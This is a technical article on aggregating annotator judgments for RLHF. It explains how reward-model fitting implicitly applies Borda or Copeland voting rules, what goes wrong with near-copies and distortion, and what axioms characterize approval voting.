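# Approval-based aggregation of annotator feedback for aligning language models

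## From annotators' judgments to a trained model

Developers first train a large language model on a huge corpus to predict what text comes next. The resulting model imitates whatever the corpus contains, including abuse and errors. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on human judgments. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's responses to a prompt, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and developers adjust the language model until the second model scores its responses highly.

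Approval-based aggregation would change the question that developers ask annotators. Usually an annotator says which of two responses is better. On an approval ballot, the annotator marks every acceptable response, which may be one, several or none, and developers then count the marks. The format comes from approval voting, an election method in which a voter may support any number of candidates. (The "approval-directed agents" discussed in AI safety research are a different idea. They are systems that choose each action by estimating how highly an overseer would rate it.) Most of the theory of approval ballots concerns elections. There is less evidence about annotators, and even less about models trained on their approvals.

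### The three steps

RLHF began outside language modeling. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a human compared short segments of a learning agent's behavior, and the agent inferred from those comparisons the reward that its environment did not supply. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). The procedure then took its familiar form with OpenAI's InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

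For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors read prompts and ranked between four and nine responses to each. The researchers split every ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four responses gave six comparisons and a ranking of nine gave 36. Ziegler and colleagues had asked people to pick the best of four responses, which spreads the time spent reading the prompt over more options. In early trials they had also asked for a score on an absolute scale, but people found it hard to make fine distinctions consistently that way, and in synthetic tests comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

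Next, the developers fit a reward model, a learned function $r$ that gives each prompt $x$ and response $y$ a single score. The link between scores and judgments is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ is $\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores mean a 50% chance. A lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded judgments most probable, by minimizing

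$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $y^+$ is the response that the annotator preferred and $y^-$ the one that lost. Since the reward model is usually itself an adapted language model, it can also score responses that no annotator has read.

In the last step the developers train the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution $\pi(y\mid x)$ over responses to each prompt. They want high scores, but they charge the policy for drifting away from the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. In the notation of Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the objective is

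$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence term measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. A large $\beta$ weakens the penalty for moving away, whereas Ziegler's team and OpenAI put $\beta$ in front of the penalty, so in their papers a large value strengthens it. The penalty keeps the policy producing the kinds of text for which the reward model's scores are meaningful. It also preserves some variety, and in Ziegler's experiments on writing style, where annotators judged only the style, it kept the text coherent.

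If the optimization succeeds completely, each response's new probability is its old probability times $e^{\beta r}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Here $r$ is the response's score, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the scores affect the policy. If two responses' scores differ by half a point, training multiplies the odds of the higher-scored one against the other by about 1.6 when $\beta=1$ and by about 148 when $\beta=10$. When $\beta$ is large, a small error in how the second step reconciled the annotators' judgments can therefore make the model almost certain to give users the worse response.

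Direct preference optimization, now a popular variant, trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Developers now also steer models by written principles. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, describes post-training aimed at the values in a written constitution. It also lists "preference selection" first among the tasks of Anthropic's paid workers, so human choices between responses are still used in training.

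### Why fitting one reward is a vote

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response has one true score and that annotators depart from it only by chance. Suppose seven of ten annotators prefer the first of two responses. With nothing else to fit, training sets the gap between the scores at $\log(7/3)$, or about 0.85. That is a sensible estimate if all ten share a mild preference for the first response and each has a 30% chance of picking the other. If instead seven firmly want the first response and three firmly want the second, the gap is a compromise that matches nobody's opinion, produced by a rule that nobody chose. Halpern and colleagues say that reward modeling then stops being only statistical estimation and becomes preference aggregation, the subject of voting theory. They show that the rule implicit in the fit is close to the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method.

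Annotators disagree often enough for this to matter. The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. That figure doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from mistakes and how much from differences of opinion, so in *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual annotations in two datasets of real comparisons. Even after setting aside pairs on which annotators had recorded only ties or slight preferences, they found that annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of about 10,000 pairs in one dataset and 24% of about 12,000 in the other. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and coded the causes of disagreement, allowing more than one per pair. Verbosity played a part in 38% and 44% of the sampled pairs, and errors in the responses in only 14% and 24%.

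One of their examples is a prompt asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, with one response of 356 words and another of 53. Annotators can prefer either response without being mistaken, but if they disagreed about whether a response gives the right dose of a medicine, at least one of them would be wrong. A larger panel gets closer to the truth on a question of fact, provided that its members are right more often than not and do not all make the same mistakes. On a question of taste or value, a larger panel only measures the split more precisely, and somebody still has to decide what the model should do about it.

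The kind of disagreement a developer faces depends partly on the annotators' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to review. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold some authority, as a representative sample of the public entitled to a say in how the system behaves. If annotators are extending the designers' judgment, dissent is error, and the designers can overrule it or drop the dissenter. OpenAI came close to this with InstructGPT. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they chose contractors partly by how well the contractors agreed with them. If annotators are supplying evidence, a majority verdict can be justified for a question of fact, but not for a question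 about what a community thinks, because there the finding is the percentage who hold each view. If annotators have authority, the question is how to count their judgments fairly, and Coyne thinks answering it takes further moral argument.

Most datasets are not sorted in this way. Annotators told to check that responses are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", as OpenAI's were, have to guess whether to judge by company policy, community standards or their own opinion. Coyne suspects that this accounts for some of the disagreement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many annotations express no real preference. If that is right, some of the apparent public disagreement comes from people who answered only because they were asked, and neither kind of aggregation can correct for this, even with a better voting rule.

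### Holding the vote in the open

Since fitting a reward model aggregates annotators' judgments anyway, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) propose in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers choose the aggregation rule deliberately. In their simplest version, a jury of annotators ranks the responses to each prompt, and an explicit voting rule combines their rankings into one collective ranking before the reward model is trained. In a second version, developers first train a model to predict how an annotator with given characteristics would rate a response. They then simulate ratings from a sample that represents everyone with a stake in the system, and combine those ratings into one reward. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) takes the same approach, with a pipeline in which developers can replace the voting rule without changing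 the rest.

Conitzer and colleagues would also let annotators choose how to give their feedback. The options they list include approval votes, pairwise comparisons, full or partial rankings, numerical ratings, and free text that a language model translates into one of the other forms. They want a format to be natural to give, informative about what people value, and usable in training. Free-text comments meet the first two conditions but were not usable in training with the methods of 2024. Their paper is a research agenda and reports no training experiments, so it does not show how well approval votes would meet any of the three conditions.

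### Four ballots and eleven annotators

Four of these formats matter here. A pairwise comparison records which of two responses is better. A ranking puts all the responses in order. An approval ballot is the unordered set of responses that the annotator marks as acceptable. A combined ballot is a ranking that also shows which responses are acceptable.

Suppose eleven annotators rank three responses, A, B and C. Five rank them A, C, B, four rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, B, A. The prompt might ask whether a city should close its center to cars, with A arguing for it, B arguing against it, and C presenting both cases. But eleven people trying to work out which of three explanations of a chemical reaction is correct could produce the same rankings, and nobody could tell from the rankings alone which kind of question they had been asked.

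| Annotators | Comparisons, if asked about every pair | Ranking | Approval ballot | Combined ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | A over C, A over B, C over B | A, C, B | {A} or {A, C} | A✓ C B, or A✓ C✓ B |
| Four | B over C, B over A, C over A | B, C, A | {B} or {B, C} | B✓ C A, or B✓ C✓ A |
| Two | C over B, C over A, B over A | C, B, A | {C} or {B, C} | C✓ B A, or C✓ B✓ A |

The last two columns offer a choice because a ranking does not determine which responses an annotator approves. That also depends on the annotator's approval threshold, the level of quality above which a response counts as acceptable. One member of the group of five may think C a decent answer while another, with the same ranking, finds it evasive. Either could also approve all three responses or none. Nor does an approval ballot determine a ranking, since someone who likes B best and someone who likes C best can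 both submit {B, C}. A combined ballot records both the ranking and the approvals.

A comparison records only which of the two options shown the annotator prefers. An annotator from the group of five who sees only B and C will record "C over B", as will an annotator from the group of two, so the data won't show that the first annotator's favorite is A. This is common in practice, since annotation projects rarely ask every annotator about every pair.

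Ranking and approval also require different amounts of work from annotators. A full ranking of nine responses determines the order of all 36 pairs, whereas an approval ballot takes nine yes-or-no decisions. Whether people find a yes-or-no decision easier than a comparison has to be tested empirically.

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list binary critique among the standard types of feedback, and OpenAI's contractors ticked boxes for faults such as invented facts or content unfit for a customer assistant while ranking responses. Those boxes don't record approval, because a response can have none of the listed faults and still be useless. Approval ballots on model responses are scarcer. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, collected some in Malaysia. For each of 107 prompts, three of the 20 participants judged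 three responses. Participants accepted more than one response on 70% of the ballots, which a forced choice would have hidden. The sample is small, and the researchers trained no model on the results.

### Better by which standard?

Whether approvals combine judgments better than comparisons do depends on what "better" means, and voting theorists and machine-learning researchers have tended to define it differently. Dai and Fleisig (2024) observe in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that work on RLHF has looked almost entirely at generalization, which is how well a reward model predicts judgments on new text. That test is reasonable when annotators broadly agree, but when they disagree, a model can predict the average judgment very well and still be unfair to some of them.

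Voting theorists judge rules by axioms, conditions that a fair rule should meet whatever the voters want. One is that if every annotator prefers A to B, the result should rank A above B. Another is that adding a near-copy of B to the list should not change how A ranks against B. Economists more often ask about total utility, the sum of what everyone gains from the outcome, but the eleven rankings don't show how strongly each annotator prefers one answer to another. The five who put C second may find it nearly as good as A or barely better than B. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no method that uses only comparisons can reliably find the model people would most prefer, because comparisons cannot show whether correcting a factual error on one prompt is worth more than improving the style on another. An approval mark adds a little of the missing information,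 though how much depends on where each annotator sets the threshold for approval.

For the prompt about the chemical reaction, neither test is the natural one, and a developer should ask which ballot format most often leads to the correct explanation. For the prompt about cars, the four annotators who favor B might say that no single winner is fair to them, and that four annotators out of eleven should have about four elevenths of the influence over what the model tells people. Each ballot also takes money and attention, so a format that does slightly worse per ballot may still be the better choice if annotators can fill in twice as many.

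Results about elections do not automatically apply to these questions. Dai and Fleisig point out that an election has a fixed list of candidates and voters who can usually consider all of them, while an annotator sees only a small sample of an unlimited set of possible responses. RLHF also has to score responses that nobody has judged. A theorem about which of A, B and C should win does not determine how a reward model trained on the same ballots will score a fourth response, D.

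## What pairwise comparison does with disagreement

Approval ballots have to improve on what developers already do, so we start with how the usual method of fitting a reward model combines conflicting comparisons. A real reward model shares parameters across many prompts and learns from only a few comparisons on each. The analysis is much simpler in an idealized case with one prompt, a short list of responses, unlimited comparisons, and a score for each response that training can set independently of the others.

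### The voting rule inside the fit

Let $P(y\succ z)$ be the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$, and suppose developers draw both members of each pair independently from the same distribution $D$ over the candidates. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model then means minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\mathbb{E}_{y,z\sim D}\big[P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big].$$

Each response enters this loss both as a winner and as a loser. Raising its score reduces the loss on the comparisons it won and increases the loss on those it lost. At the minimum the two effects cancel, so the derivative with respect to $r(y)$ is zero, which works out as

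$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[P(y\succ z)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the Borda score of $y$, the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn response (a response drawn against itself counts as half a win). The left-hand side is the average win rate that the fitted model predicts for $y$. This is the same strictly increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score gets a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on calculating tournament results.

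Of the eleven annotators, five rank the responses A, C, B, four rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, B, A. If each annotator gives a response one point for every rival ranked below it, C wins with 13 points, and A and B get 10 each. The fitted model scores C higher than A and B by $\log(13/9)$, or 0.37, so it predicts that C beats each of them 59% of the time. But 55% of the annotators prefer C to A and 64% prefer C to B, so the prediction matches C's average win rate but not its rate against either response. The model also gives A and B equal scores, although six of the eleven annotators prefer B to A.

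C wins even though only two people put it first, because nobody put it last. Critics of Borda have long complained that it favors bland options over distinctive ones. The developer may well want that for the prompt about closing a city center to cars, where C presents both cases. For the prompt about a chemical reaction, a middle position has no merit of its own, and C may be a wrong explanation that nobody ranked last.

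Halpern and colleagues report that many developers first reduce the judgments on each pair to the majority's choice and treat the minority's answers as noise. The same derivation then applies, with every $P$ replaced by 1 or 0. The reward ranks responses by how many pairwise majority votes they win, which is the Copeland rule. C wins two, B wins one and A wins none.

Taking majorities this way treats a vote of six to five the same as eleven to nothing. It also leaves the size of the gaps between scores undetermined. When the verdicts form a consistent order, as they do here, widening the gaps always improves the fit, so no finite scores are best. The gap between C and A then depends on when training stops and how strongly developers penalize large scores, not on the annotators. The policy's odds depend exponentially on these gaps.

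### Near-copies

Now suppose the list also contains A2, a near-copy of A that every annotator ranks just below A.

| Response | Borda points | Borda points with A2 | Majority contests won | Contests won with A2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 21 | 0 | 1 |
| A2 | – | 10 | – | 0 |
| B | 10 | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 13 | 19 | 2 | 3 |

The annotators' opinions of A, B and C have not changed, but A now beats C by 21 points to 19 because it gains 11 points against its own copy, A2. In the fitted rewards, A goes from 0.37 behind C to about 0.19 ahead. With the policy's strength parameter $\beta$ at 10, training without A2 multiplies the odds of C against A by about 40, while training with A2 multiplies the odds of A against C by about 7.

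The Copeland winner stays the same, since a response that beats A by majority also beats a copy of A. (An approval count would not move either, provided that the copy did not shift anyone's threshold.)

Near-identical candidates are rare in elections but common among language model responses. Developers usually sample several responses from one model, which tends to repeat its most likely answer in different words. The number of copies then reflects how often the model produces that answer, but it affects the reward as if it were information about what people want.

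Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard fit has this weakness and propose a weighted loss to repair it. Each response gets a weight $w(y)$, the share of the space of possible responses that lies nearer to $y$ than to any other candidate. Responses in a crowded region split that region's weight between them. Training then minimizes

$$-\sum_{y\neq z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2,$$

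where the second term keeps the scores finite. Suppose A, B and C each started with a third of the space, and A2 takes half of A's third. Ignoring the second term, the weighted Borda scores are 0.561 for C and 0.553 for A, so C is back in front, but only just.

The margin is thin because the example breaks an assumption of the theorem. Procaccia and colleagues assume that preferences change gradually as the text changes, so that annotators split almost evenly between two nearly identical responses. In the example, all eleven prefer A to A2. If they had split evenly, adding A2 would have left the weighted scores of A, B and C unchanged. It would still have shifted the ordinary count slightly, breaking the tie between A and B in B's favor. In an experiment with neural networks, Procaccia and colleagues found that near-copies affected the standard fit significantly more than the weighted one.

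The weights depend on how the developer measures distance between responses. If distance is based on meaning, a 50-word and a 350-word version of the same answer are nearly identical. But studies of verbosity show that annotators often disagree about length, and the theorem rules out preferences that change sharply between nearly identical responses.

### How a fit can reverse a unanimous preference

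When every response has its own score, the Bradley-Terry fit at least preserves unanimous preferences. If everyone prefers $y$ to $z$, then $y$ does at least as well as $z$ against every other response and beats $z$ directly, so $y$ has a higher Borda score. This guarantee can fail for a real reward model, which calculates scores from shared parameters.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves this for linear rewards, $r(y)=\langle\theta,\phi(y)\rangle$, where $\phi(y)$ is a fixed list of features and training chooses only the weights $\theta$. Freezing a language model and training one new layer on top of it produces a reward of this kind. The result covers the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad class of other convex losses, and holds even when the developer knows every annotator's complete ranking.

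Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show the mechanism with a small example, filled in here with numbers. One annotator judges responses by detail and accuracy, giving accuracy twice the weight. Response $a$ has one unit more detail than $b$ and equal accuracy. Response $c$ has 0.1 less detail than $b$ and 0.1 more accuracy. The annotator therefore ranks them $a$, $c$, $b$.

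Suppose training must keep the weight vector at length 1. Two of the three comparisons, $a$ over $b$ and $a$ over $c$, involve a large difference in detail, so fitting them well improves the overall fit more than fitting the small difference between $b$ and $c$. The best weights are about 1.00 for detail and 0.06 for accuracy. With those weights, $b$ outscores $c$, even though the only annotator prefers $c$.

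When two annotators disagree about a pair, the loss penalizes a large reward gap in either direction, so their disagreement limits the size of the weights without an imposed constraint. The most frequent comparisons, and those between the most different responses, then largely determine how the weight is distributed. Ge and colleagues build their proof on two groups of annotators who disagree about three responses. They add a near-copy of each response, arranged so that both groups agree on how to rank one pair of copies, and the fitted reward ranks that pair the opposite way.

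Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure persists with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. They conjecture that it extends to transformers of fixed size. Majority labels don't solve the problem either. Ge and colleagues show that every linear rule based only on majority verdicts violates unanimity for some set of annotators.

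Their own fix builds the ranking from the top down. It gives first place to the response with the highest Copeland score among those that some linear reward could rank first, then fills second place the same way, and excludes any ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual loss and change the data instead. Linear rewards satisfy unanimity again if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and all have the same length there. Developers can equalize the lengths by rescaling, but even coverage may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting more.

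These theorems show that the failure can happen, but not how often it happens in a production reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy note that unanimity becomes less likely as the number of raters grows, and they consider the result more relevant to a developer who treats a handful of written principles as the voters. The failure comes from fitting shared parameters, so changing the type of ballot would not by itself remove it.

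### What comparisons leave out

A developer may want the policy with the highest average utility, but comparisons show only which response each annotator prefers, not by how much. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much average utility can be lost as a result in *Distortion of AI Alignment*.

They give each annotator $i$ a utility $u_i(y)$ between 0 and 1 for every response, and assume that the annotator prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability $\sigma\big(\eta\,(u_i(y)-u_i(z))\big)$. The number $\eta$ measures how reliably people's answers follow their utilities. (Gölz and colleagues write it as $\beta$, which here already stands for the strength of policy training.) The distortion of a method is the worst case, over all populations, of

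$$\frac{\text{highest average utility any policy could achieve}}{\text{average utility of the policy the method produces}}.$$

A distortion of 1 is perfect. A distortion of 2.5 means that some population gets only 40% of the utility it could have had.

The chance of preferring $y$ rises with the difference in utility along a logistic curve, which flattens out. An annotator who slightly prefers $y$ already votes for it noticeably more than half the time, and an overwhelming preference can raise that rate to at most 100%. Weak preferences therefore count for too much relative to strong ones. If the chance rose in a straight line instead, win rates would reveal average utilities exactly.

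An example with $\eta=5$ has one special response and many ordinary ones. A fifth of the annotators value the special response at 1 and the others at 0. The other four fifths value it at 0 and each ordinary response at 0.1. The first group chooses the special response over an ordinary one 99% of the time and the second group 38% of the time, so it wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. Comparisons between ordinary responses also split evenly, because each annotator values them equally. The special response has an average utility of 0.2 against 0.08 for the rest, yet the comparisons look just as they would if everyone were indifferent. With one comparison per annotator, no method can do better than guessing, however much data is collected.

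Gölz and colleagues use examples of this form to prove that no method limited to one comparison per annotator can guarantee a distortion below

$$\kappa(\eta)=\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

which is about 2.5 when $\eta=5$ and close to $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large. For the Borda rule, and hence for an RLHF policy free to move as far as it likes from the base model, they prove an upper bound of $\kappa(\eta)^2$. They also show that for large $\eta$ its distortion is at least about $\eta$, so it lies somewhere between order $\eta$ and order $\eta^2$, and is worse than it needs to be.

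A developer can detect disagreement that single comparisons hide by asking each annotator for a second comparison and recording who gave which answers. In the example, each annotator could compare the special response with two different ordinary ones. If all of them were indifferent, 25% would choose the special response both times. With the two groups described, and answers that are independent once a person's utilities are fixed, 31% would. The excess shows that some annotators favor the special response. Halpern and colleagues survey more general results. In models where each annotator's reward is linear in known features, and under some further conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the whole mix of annotator types.

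An approval ballot also collects several judgments from one person. If it did better than single comparisons from different annotators, the extra judgments might be the only reason, so a fair test would compare it with several comparisons linked to the same annotator.

The extra information helps only if the method can use it to choose the response with higher average utility. Gölz and colleagues adjust the example slightly so that this response narrowly loses to every rival. The same bound then applies to any rule that gives such a loser no more than an equal share of the probability, however many comparisons each person makes. Borda meets this condition, as do most rules that voting theorists recommend. To get the higher average utility, a developer would have to choose a response that a majority rejects in every pairwise comparison.

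### Nash learning from human feedback

One method achieves the lowest possible distortion for single comparisons. It drops the reward model and works with the pairwise preferences directly. Let $M(y,z)=P(y\succ z)-P(z\succ y)$ be the margin by which annotators prefer $y$ to $z$. A maximal lottery, a concept from voting theory, is a probability distribution $p$ over responses that no other distribution $q$ beats on average:

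$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p,\;z\sim q}\big[M(y,z)\big]\ge 0\quad\text{for every } q.$$

Such a distribution always exists, even when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses 1, 2, 3 from best to worst, a third rank them 2, 3, 1, and a third rank them 3, 1, 2. Then two thirds prefer 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. A single reward must either score one response highest or score all three equally. The maximal lottery gives each response a probability of one third.

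Nash learning from human feedback extends this to a language model. Two policies play a game in which each is rewarded for producing the response annotators would prefer. Training searches for the equilibrium, usually by having the policy play against versions of itself. As in RLHF, a penalty keeps the policy near the base model.

Gölz and colleagues prove that this method's distortion is exactly $\kappa(\eta)$, the best that any method can guarantee from one comparison per annotator. An equilibrium policy at least ties with every rival policy, including the one with the highest average utility, so the proof converts win rates into utilities only once. Borda compares responses by their results against an average rival, so its proof needs two conversions, each of which multiplies the distortion bound by $\kappa$.

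In the eleven-annotator example, the maximal lottery puts all its probability on C, because C beats both A and B by majority. Adding A2 does not change this. But the lottery does not share influence among the annotators, because A, which five favor, and B, which four favor, get no probability. Halpern and colleagues add that exact copies never affect a maximal lottery, but near-copies can, however close they are.

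The gap between the two methods widens when developers limit how far the policy may move from the base model. RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with $\eta$. In the worst case that Gölz and colleagues construct, one of three responses dominates the comparison data, but the base model almost never produces it. The rewards of the other two depend almost entirely on how each does against that response, and they come out in the wrong order. The policy is limited to those two and picks the worse one. Nash learning still keeps its bound of $\kappa(\eta)$.

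Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, reply that this blow-up comes from the mismatch between comparison data and base model, not from disagreement itself. (Haghtalab is an author of both papers.) They show that RLHF with clipped rewards has distortion of order $\eta$, which is optimal up to a constant, when developers draw the compared responses from the base model's output distribution. If the distributions differ, distortion also grows with the size of the mismatch.

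Actual losses may be much smaller than these worst cases. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) simulated one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees, trained on those comparisons, and measured utility with held-out ratings. For the worst-served group, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28. Their method, which serves different groups differently, reduced it to 1.08. Rating four coffees is very different from judging open-ended text, but if losses on text were similarly small, approval ballots would have less utility to recover than the worst-case theorems suggest.

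### The defense of the standard method

RLHF has produced useful assistants for years even though it fails many of the axioms of voting theory. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. They assume that for each prompt exactly one annotator judges every pair of responses, though different annotators may judge different pairs. Every $P(y\succ z)$ is then 0 or 1, so the Borda and Copeland rules give the same order. If one response wins all its comparisons, it gets the highest reward, and if the comparisons form a consistent ranking, the rewards follow that ranking. Unanimity can still fail. If the comparisons among three responses form a cycle, all three get the same reward, even though the only person who compared the first two preferred the first.

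They argue that this condition is common because a second annotator on every pair would double the cost of labeling. The condition holds for OpenAI's InstructGPT procedure when one contractor ranks all the responses to a prompt, and for any dataset with two responses and one label per prompt. It fails when several people judge each pair, as in the two datasets in which Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement. For such datasets, Xiao and colleagues recommend using majority labels, which restores the Copeland rule. They call the good behavior of standard RLHF largely incidental because it results from tight budgets.

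When only one annotator compares each pair, the "majority" that the theorem protects is also just that annotator's preference. Suppose a developer picks one of the eleven annotators at random for each of the three pairs, with repeats allowed. C, which beats both rivals in the full group, wins both its recorded comparisons only 35% of the time. A wins both of its comparisons 21% of the time and B 20%, and in the remaining 25% the comparisons form a cycle. If one randomly chosen annotator ranks all three responses, the reward reproduces that person's ranking, and C comes first only two times in eleven.

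Such accidents can average out over thousands of prompts, because a reward model with shared parameters treats similar pairs on different prompts much like repeated judgments of one pair. But to the extent that it does, the effective values of $P$ are no longer 0 or 1, so the condition behind the defense no longer holds and the fit moves back toward Borda.

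## Counting approvals: the rule and its axioms

Under approval voting, each annotator marks any number of the responses to a prompt, and the response with the most marks wins. If $A_i$ is the set that annotator $i$ marks, the approval score of a response $y$ is

$$s(y)=\big|\{i : y\in A_i\}\big|.$$

The rule returns the response with the highest score, or all the responses that tie for it. Brams and Fishburn (1978) gave the method its classic analysis in *Approval Voting*. An annotator can fill in a ballot of $m$ responses in $2^m$ ways, but only $2^m-1$ differ in effect, because marking everything and marking nothing both leave the order unchanged.

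Their opening example is the 1970 race for the US Senate in New York. James Buckley, a conservative, won with 39% of the vote, while the more liberal Richard Ottinger and Charles Goodell took 37% and 24%. They quote an estimate that approval voting would have elected Goodell with about 59%, against about 55% for each rival, because supporters of both rivals would have marked Goodell too. C, the compromise response, is in a similar position among the eleven annotators.

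Voting theorists proved the results below for elections. Their proofs also apply to a panel of annotators who all judge the same responses, but not to a trained reward model.

### What adding up marks guarantees

Approval voting is anonymous, so two annotators can swap ballots without changing the result. It is also neutral, so relabeling the responses doesn't change which one wins. Anonymity is less obviously desirable in annotation than in an election. Conitzer and colleagues point out that developers may want to give more weight to experienced evaluators, or less to evaluators who influence one another.

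The rule is also monotone. An extra mark never hurts the response that receives it, and if that response was tied for first place, the mark makes it the sole winner.

Consistency requires that if some responses win in both of two separate batches of annotators, exactly those responses win when the developer pools the batches. Approval scores add up, so a response that leads in both batches leads in the total. The Copeland rule, which developers implicitly use when they train on majority labels, can violate consistency. Suppose the first batch has six annotators, two with each of the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each response wins one majority contest, so all three tie. In a second batch of three, two annotators rank A, C, B and one ranks C, B, A, so A wins both its contests. Consistency requires A to win overall, but C wins because it beats both A and B by five to four among all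 nine annotators.

### Why these axioms single out one rule

Peter Fishburn published axioms that only approval voting satisfies in 1978. Brandl and Peters, in *Approval voting under dichotomous preferences* (2022), collect eight such characterizations and derive them all from one base theorem. It says that approval voting is the only rule for approval ballots with these properties:

- **Consistency**, as defined above.
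- **Faithfulness.** If there is only one annotator, the winners are exactly the responses that annotator marks.
- **Disjoint equality.** If there are two annotators and their ballots have no response in common, every response that either of them marks ties for first place.

Peters (2021), in a lecture also titled *Approval Voting*, gives a short proof that can be illustrated with the eleven annotators. Suppose each marks only a favorite, so that A has five marks, B four and C two, and suppose a rule with these three properties nevertheless elects B. Pair each annotator with a new one. The partners of those who marked A mark only B, the partners of those who marked B mark only A, and the partners of those who marked C mark both A and B. By disjoint equality, A and B both win in every pair. C wins only in the last two pairs, so by consistency the 22 ballots together produce a tie between A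 and B.

Of the eleven partner ballots, five are {B}, four are {A} and two are {A, B}. Four of the {B} ballots tie with the four {A} ballots, and the fifth makes B the sole winner among the partners. If B also won on the original eleven ballots, then by consistency B alone would win on all 22, which contradicts the tie on those 22 ballots. The same argument rules out C, so the rule must elect A.

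Disjoint equality is the most contestable of these axioms. If one annotator marks a single response and another marks four different ones, all five must tie. A mark from someone who approves almost everything therefore counts as much as a mark from someone who rarely approves anything. A developer could instead split each annotator's single vote equally among the responses they mark. *Voting with Partial Orders* (2024) characterizes the broader family of "size approval" rules, in which a mark may count for less when the ballot contains more marks.

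Dividing each annotator's vote equally among the responses they mark brings back the problem of near-copies. Suppose five annotators mark only A and six mark both B and C. A wins with 5 votes, while B and C get 3 each. If the list also contains A2, a near-copy of A, and the five annotators mark both versions, A and A2 get 2.5 votes each and lose to B and C. Under approval voting, B and C lead with six marks each, with or without A2.

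Peters notes that strategyproofness, independence of clones, and independence of losing candidates can each replace disjoint equality, given anonymity and neutrality. In *Approval Voting on Dichotomous Preferences*, Vorsatz shows, without assuming consistency, that only approval voting is anonymous, neutral, strategyproof and strictly monotone. This result extends Kenneth May's 1952 theorem about majority rule between two options.

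These theorems are a good reason to count approval ballots by simple addition, but much less of a reason to collect approvals in the first place. *Approval voting without ballot restrictions* observes that such studies usually assume opinions come as approval ballots or dichotomous preferences before addressing how to combine them.

### When every response is simply good or bad

The strongest results assume dichotomous preferences, meaning that each annotator sorts the responses into good and bad and is indifferent between responses within each group. This may be nearly true for explanations of a chemical reaction, if annotators care only whether an explanation is correct.

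An annotator with such preferences cannot do better than to mark honestly, choosing every good response and no bad one, whatever the others do. Marking a response, good or bad, can change the result only in that response's favor. Any ballot but the honest one gives a worse result in some cases. Brams and Fishburn prove that approval voting is the only single-ballot system without rankings that has this property for all dichotomous preferences.

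The winner also loses no majority contest. Compare the scores of two responses, $y$ and $z$. Annotators who mark both, or neither, add nothing to the difference, so

$$s(y)-s(z)=N(y\succ z)-N(z\succ y),$$

where $N(y\succ z)$ is the number of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$. The difference in approval scores is therefore exactly the majority margin. A response with the highest score beats or ties every rival, and majority preferences cannot form a cycle. Brams and Fishburn show that every other single-ballot system without rankings sometimes elects a candidate who loses a majority contest, even when all voters have dichotomous preferences.

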